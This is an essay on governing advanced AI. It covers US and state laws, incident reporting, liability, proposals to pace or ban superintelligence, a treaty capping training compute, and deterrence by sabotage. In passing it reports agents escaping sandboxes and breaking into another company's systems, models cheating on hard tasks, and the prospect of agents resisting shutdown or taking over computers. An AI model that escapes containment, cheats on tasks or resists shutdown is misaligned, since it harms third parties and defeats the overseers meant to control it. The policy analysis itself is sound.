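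CAISI also depends on companies' consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that earlier agreements gave CAISI's parent agency access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, before and after release. The agreements did not cover every leading developer or require the government to publish the results. The report also describes federal policy shifting from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, to protecting AI from external threats. An agency with that focus may examine how well a model can hack without inspecting the sandbox in which the company tests it.

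More money alone would not give CAISI the right to enter a laboratory or see its logs. A well-funded testing body can also fail to contain its own agents, as AISI found in July. If CAISI grows, it will run more dangerous tests itself, so outsiders should inspect its containment too.

### Three bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require leading developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their advanced models in case of an imminent or catastrophic risk. The bill would fill a gap left when California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a shutdown requirement, in 2024. But OpenAI could already shut down its agents in July, and did so once it understood what they were doing. The bill would help more if it also required developers to hold regular drills and let the staff on duty shut models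 down.

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would have made more difference in July. The act would require developers of the most advanced models to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days. The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. The July break-in would very probably have counted as a security breach or a safety incident, so the developer would have had to report it by 27 July.

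The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers could not deploy an advanced system without taking part, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The July agents' behaviour would easily meet the bill's broad definition of loss of control. But the ban applies to deployment, so it might not stop a company from using an untested model internally.

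Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September 2025, and Moran introduced the reporting bill on 25 June 2026. The Kill Switch Act followed that summer. None of the three had become law by early August 2026. Any that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create a national standard for transparency, audits and incident reports. Its effect on containment would depend on how strict the standard is. One set of rules would be simpler for companies, but a weak national rule that replaced the state laws could eliminate the audits Illinois requires.

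### Making developers pay for harm

A reporting law requires developers to tell officials about harm, but not to compensate the victim. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause, as Wiener's office says, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly give victims no right to sue for violations. Victims can still sue under ordinary law. Hugging Face, for example, could try to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and the decision to let the June run continue would be useful evidence.

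Proving fault is harder when several companies are involved. In Anthropic's July cases, Anthropic and the testing company Irregular could each blame the other for the open internet connection. New York's law preserves a developer's right to argue that another party was responsible.

Strict liability would make developers pay for harm even if nobody proves they were careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes this approach to defective software, including AI, for products sold from 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. In 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, a federal product liability law for AI. Product liability is much better suited to a chatbot that injures a customer than to an unreleased model that attacks a third party.

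Liability can improve containment by making escapes expensive, but only up to what a company can pay. If p is the probability of an accident, H the harm and W the company's wealth, the company expects to pay

p × min(H, W)

where min means the smaller of the two. Suppose that an accident would cause $500 billion of harm and the company is worth $50 billion. The company bears at most a tenth of the expected cost, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident. Compulsory insurance could raise the amount available, although insurers would struggle to price an event that has never happened. Liability is therefore better suited to break-ins like the one in July than to the disasters that worry security officials most.

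### Cost, verification and candour

The cost objection to the current laws is fairly weak because their main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, most of which already publish safety frameworks. All three states would also let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal reporting rule, but none exists yet. Until one does, a company may have to report one event to three states and the EU, on different deadlines, while its engineers are still trying to stop an agent. A single form sent to every authority would remove most of that burden.

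The burden of reporting would matter more if legislators set the threshold too low. Leading models cheat so often on hard tasks that a duty to report every departure from instructions would produce more reports than a small agency could handle. A better rule would require a report whenever an agent reaches a system that its operator has no authority to use, even if no damage follows. That rule would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's July cases, but not ordinary cheating inside a sandbox.

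Weak verification is a more serious problem. Covino and colleagues complain that the state laws require little more than a summary of a reportable incident, and officials cannot check a summary without the records behind it. Illinois's audits could help, as could the protection that California and Illinois give to employees who report dangers. But this protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks, and SB 53's amendments removed contractors from it. Outside testing companies often build and run the environments meant to contain AI systems during tests, so their staff may be among the first to notice a fault.

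Compulsory reports can also make companies less candid. A company that expects a report to be used in court may ask its lawyers to write it, and its engineers may put less in writing. The usual response is to give reports legal protection. The three states exempt incident reports from public records laws, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That principle has not been tested in a real dispute, and it would not stop a victim from suing.

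Protected reports also do little to help other developers. The states will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few large developers, officials may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep a company anonymous. OpenAI and Anthropic published far more about their models' escapes than the states' reports are likely to contain.

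If companies must report only the incidents they discover, they may be discouraged from looking. Anthropic found its first three cases by searching old test runs, and a company that had not searched would have had nothing to report. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports. Such a check after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July might have prompted OpenAI to examine its own agents three days sooner. Regulators could also require developers to keep complete logs of high-risk tests and search them regularly, and could set lower penalties for faults that a company finds and reports itself.

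## Limits on building the most capable systems

Reporting laws mostly apply after a developer has built a system. Some people think this is too late, and that developers should have to show how they would contain a system before they build it. Their proposals range from a voluntary slowdown to a worldwide treaty against large training runs. A rival strategy relies on states sabotaging one another's projects.

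### The case for waiting

People who want to wait before building the most capable systems argue that developers cannot yet show that their safeguards will hold, and that a failure might leave no second chance. The first point has good support. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that AISI thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The point about second chances is a forecast, since operators recovered from the 2026 escapes.

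In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that waiting makes sense even if disaster is unlikely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, while the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks. The 10 per cent figure is a summary of opinions, however, whereas nuclear engineers can usually base their estimates on tested components.

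A delay is only useful if researchers can learn something during it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks they now can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that when people proposed a pause in 2023, models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for using the time well, but it could also be used to postpone a delay indefinitely, because next year's models will always be more informative than this year's.

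Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delaying the most capable systems will also delay those cures, and people will die who would otherwise have lived.

### A national ban

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also describes a pause on all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has set rules. The agency would monitor leading systems at every stage, presumably including models that a company never releases. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. A person could get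 up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing a nuclear weapon.

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system qualifies if it meets either definition. The first covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability directly, so the agency would have to infer it from lesser abilities. The second covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's leading models arguably meet this second definition, so the permanent ban might apply to products that millions of people use. A narrower definition would be easier to defend in court and in Congress.

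Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get. The bill had not become law by early December. The ban would bind only people under American jurisdiction. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says the United States would also have to seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere.

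Sanders had already tried to limit the supply of computing power. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Inspectors could enforce this easily, because a large building site is hard to hide. But the moratorium would still allow more capable models to be trained in existing data centres, and it would block new ones even if they were only going to run harmless services.

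### Pacing instead of pausing

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praises the statement for not calling for a slowdown now and for using the word "pacing" instead of "pause". He sees it as a compromise between what it could say and who would sign it.

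Amodei went further in September and called for developers to slow down now. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer, and the July escape had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps:

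- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify it.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff, which is a precedent for embedding evaluators in AI companies. Embedded evaluators could see models before release and observe training as it happens, whereas METR had six days at OpenAI's offices after the escape. But a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave. Amodei admits that the second step raises legal problems and would need government support. The legal problems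 probably arise because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would make such measures compulsory. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a general limit on pace, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI designs its own successors without people. Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

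To limit how fast AI can improve AI, regulators would need something to measure. They could count the computation AI agents use for research, or require people to approve each major change. Developers could easily comply with either rule formally without serving its purpose. A tired engineer who approves hundreds of changes a day is not directing the research, so evaluators would also have to check whether the people approving changes understand them and ever refuse one.

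In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to the companies' role in setting the pace, pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could preserve its lead. This is a good reason to let someone else set the limits, but it does not show that the limits are unnecessary.

So far the US government has preferred voluntary promises. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a set of safety commitments at the White House on 29 September. Amodei says the accord encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

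### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on keeping AI under human control, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors.

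Burnham called AI that builds itself a "dangerous tipping point", but the guardrails set no limit on computing power or training, and no penalty for a breach. AISI is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards will matter more than the principles, because almost any government could sign a statement that humans should stay in control. The G20 includes both the United States and China, whose participation most stricter proposals treat as essential, but it works by consensus, so either could block any demanding measure.

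### A treaty on training runs

MIRI's draft agreement is much more specific. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run it, and a technical body would handle the details. The draft limits how many calculations developers can use to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Calculations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
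| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developer reports the run in advance, uses only approved methods and gets written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical technology |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban starts at 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ at which the American state laws begin to apply. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. Under the ban, people could keep using those models but could not improve them much.

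To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would need permission to move any chips after that. The limit of 16 comes from how long a secret training run would take:

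time = calculations needed / calculations per second

Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second at full speed. At that rate, an undeclared cluster of this size would reach 10²² calculations in about a week, but would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ and break the main ban.

The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban but consider it necessary, since better methods can substitute for more chips. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. These checks might miss a few people working privately, and they would give governments unusual power over scientists.

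If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then take further action to disrupt the project. The agreement would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the will to sign it, and suggest building up to it in stages.

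### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to restrain one another without a treaty. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. A state that builds a superintelligence could use it to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and may then harm everyone, so its rivals have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They could secretly corrupt a training run, attack the data centre's computers or, at the extreme, bomb the building. A government that expects this should decide not to start the project.

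Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want states to tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. Deterrence has the main advantage of not requiring trust. It also leaves room for ordinary AI development, because the threat applies only to a bid for dominance.

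But rivals have to find a project before they can stop it. Suppose a government would gain 10 points from dominance and lose 5 if rivals sabotaged its project. If d is the chance that rivals detect the project in time and s the chance that they then stop it, the threat deters the government only if

(1 − d × s) × 10 < d × s × 5

which means that d × s must be more than two-thirds. Even rivals with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the project and an 80 per cent chance of stopping it would fall short, at 64 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how quickly secrecy weakens the threat. Scher and colleagues warn that governments may build secret facilities once they understand what superintelligence could do for them.

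It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is a definite event, but AI improves gradually, and much of the work looks the same whether a company wants a better coding agent or a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting these thresholds among their "wicked problems", which have no clear solution. States risk either attacking a harmless project on suspicion or waiting for proof until it is too late to act.

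Sabotaging another state's data centre could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat to retaliate after an attack, so a state can wait until it is sure it has been attacked, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act first, without that certainty. The targeted government might treat an explosion at its data centre as an act of war, especially if it had been building the centre for its hospitals and banks. Sabotage could even cause a loss of control if it damaged the monitoring or network controls around a dangerous model but left the model running.

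*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes an international organisation to try to fix the problem of thresholds. The organisation would hold most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few secure facilities and adjust the permitted level of capability over time. States would keep a set of graduated responses to violations. Agreed thresholds would make a mistaken attack less likely, but agreeing on them would take nearly as much cooperation as a treaty. MIRI's plan also allows states to disrupt a project that breaks the rules, so the two approaches differ mainly in how much states agree on before anyone uses force.

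### The argument from competition

Critics argue that all these limits are politically infeasible because whoever relaxes them first will win. For example, two states, A and B, can each hold back or race. The numbers are invented scores for how good each outcome is for each state, with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

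Suppose A and B each choose whether to race to build the most capable systems or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Two companies deciding whether to pay for slow, secure sandboxes face much the same choice.

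This table leaves out loss of control. Suppose both states come to believe that any race carries a 10 per cent risk of an uncontrolled system, and that each would lose 30 points if this happened, whoever built it. The expected loss is 3 points each, so both scores fall by 3 wherever at least one state races.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

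If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, scoring 3 points instead of 2. If B races, A still does better by racing, because holding back would leave it behind without removing the danger. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. With these scores, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

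Several people in the industry have described their position in almost exactly these terms. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and that Amodei favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes a July 2026 march through San Francisco, where protesters demanded that the head of every major laboratory make this promise publicly. Such a promise commits a laboratory to little, since nobody has to act until everyone does, but it would still be useful because it would show rivals that the second table is closer to the truth than the first.

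Both sides must fear the risk for restraint to hold. With these scores, each side prefers to hold back alongside a cautious rival only if it puts the risk above about 7 per cent. If B puts it at 1 per cent, the risk lowers B's expected score for racing while A holds back by only 0.3 points, to 4.7. B will therefore race, and A, expecting this, will race too. Publishing evidence about escapes may therefore help an agreement more than keeping it secret, because a government that has seen only its own evidence may think the other side is exaggerating.

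Verification can help even if neither side fears losing control. Return to the first table and suppose that the two states have agreed to hold back, and that inspectors catch a cheat early with probability v. The other state then starts racing too, and both get 1. Cheating is worth

5 × (1 − v) + 1 × v = 5 − 4v

which is less than the 3 points for keeping the agreement if v is more than 50 per cent. If sanctions cost the cheat another 2 points, inspectors need to catch only a third of cheats. An imperfect inspection system may therefore be good enough to keep an agreement that both sides already want.

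However, inspectors have to catch a violation before the project succeeds. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft is weak on this point because it lets countries keep their AI chips, so a government that threw out the inspectors could start training at once. If the chips and the factories that make them had been destroyed, that government might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of AI in the meantime.

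### Open-weight models and cheaper training

A treaty cannot recall a model that anyone has already downloaded. MIRI's draft treaty therefore tries only to prevent large improvements to published models. Even that would be hard to enforce on small clusters, because 16 H100s could reach the limit of 10²³ calculations in about ten weeks. Limits on future models would have to take effect before developers published the weights, and there is strong support for publishing them. Willison describes a statement in the summer of 2026 that defended open models as part of a long tradition of sharing software. Anthropic did not sign it, but Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

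Better methods also make any limit on computing power less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. After t years, a model that once took C calculations needs only

C / 3ᵗ

A model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train, the treaty's main limit, would take about 1.2 × 10²² four years later, and 16 chips could then train it in about nine days instead of two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone reduced the calculations needed by about as much as two years of progress.

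This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. Even if restricting research only slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the requirement would fall about fivefold over the same four years instead of 81-fold, and inspectors would have much longer to adapt.

The draft may already be out of date in another respect. It was meant to stop progress before AI could automate AI research, and Amodei reports that this automation began across the industry in the summer of 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that once systems capable of it exist, governments must control how people run them as well as how they train new ones. A treaty signed now would need more intrusive inspections than the one they drafted, because people could use a data centre that only runs existing models to design better ones.

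### What arms control and chip factories make possible

Supporters of a treaty reply that rival states have verified agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons in 1974, when each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, and the International Atomic Energy Agency now monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that this experience can help negotiators design checks that work "during periods of rivalry and low trust".

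The Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to stop four countries from building nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea left. The world has survived these failures, but MIRI thinks it might not survive a single uncontrolled superintelligence. If so, an AI treaty would have to work better than one of the most successful arms-control treaties in history.

AI is easier to monitor than many weapons in one respect, because few companies can make the necessary chips. Taiwan produces most of them, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave a small number of factories. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be very hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. To find smaller ones, the agencies would need local police, sales records and whistleblowers.

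But a smaller cluster of 5,000 H100s, running at full speed, would still pass MIRI's main limit in less than three days and reach 10²⁶ calculations in about eight months. Intelligence agencies might miss a cluster this size, so a government would depend on its rival's police to look for it honestly. Whistleblowers would be especially valuable, since a hidden data centre still needs builders, electricians and engineers.

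After finding a building, inspectors would still have to go inside to check whether its chips were training a new model or running an old one. In a June 2026 post that To Vima quotes, Anthropic wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Chips that report their own activity would be less intrusive than inspections, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years to develop. Starting that work now would be sensible even for governments that oppose a pause, because without it they will not have the option of a pause later.

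### Restraint by one side

The main warning against one country pausing alone is that a rival will use the time to advance. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even a joint pause by the two countries would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless they could enforce it worldwide.

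Slowing down instead of stopping does not avoid this limit. If a rival is L months behind and continues at full speed, while the leader moves at a fraction f of full speed, the rival catches up after

L / (1 − f) months

A country with a six-month lead would stay ahead for six months if it stopped development, or for 12 if it continued at half speed. Either way, it would lose six months of progress before its rival caught up, so a one-sided slowdown can delay dangerous abilities by no more than the original lead. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research. On these figures, the United States cannot provide that unless China slows down too.

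The calculation assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. Some companies improve their models by training them on the output of better ones, a practice called distillation, and Amodei has called for a crackdown on it. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the delay would be longer than six months.

Anthropic has argued that democracies owe much of their lead in computing power to export controls on advanced chips, and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. A longer lead would give American developers more room to slow down. However, the controls also give China a reason to build its own chip factories, which would make a later treaty harder to verify. They also give China reason to suspect that any proposed limit is another attempt to hold it back. An analysis from Fudan University in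 Shanghai presents Anthropic's proposal for a conditional pause as part of a broader strategy that includes defence work and political influence. It also notes that American and Chinese laboratories would have to pause together, under effective verification.

*FP Week in Review 43*, from the American newsletter fasterplease, is no less sceptical. It doubts that governments will do much to delay AI, citing the technology's possible benefits, political polarisation and competition with China, and does not expect companies to slow down on their own. A smaller agreement may be more realistic for now. Amodei writes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit AI development, but it would let each government learn how the other behaves after an accident before either has to trust the other to inspect its data centres.
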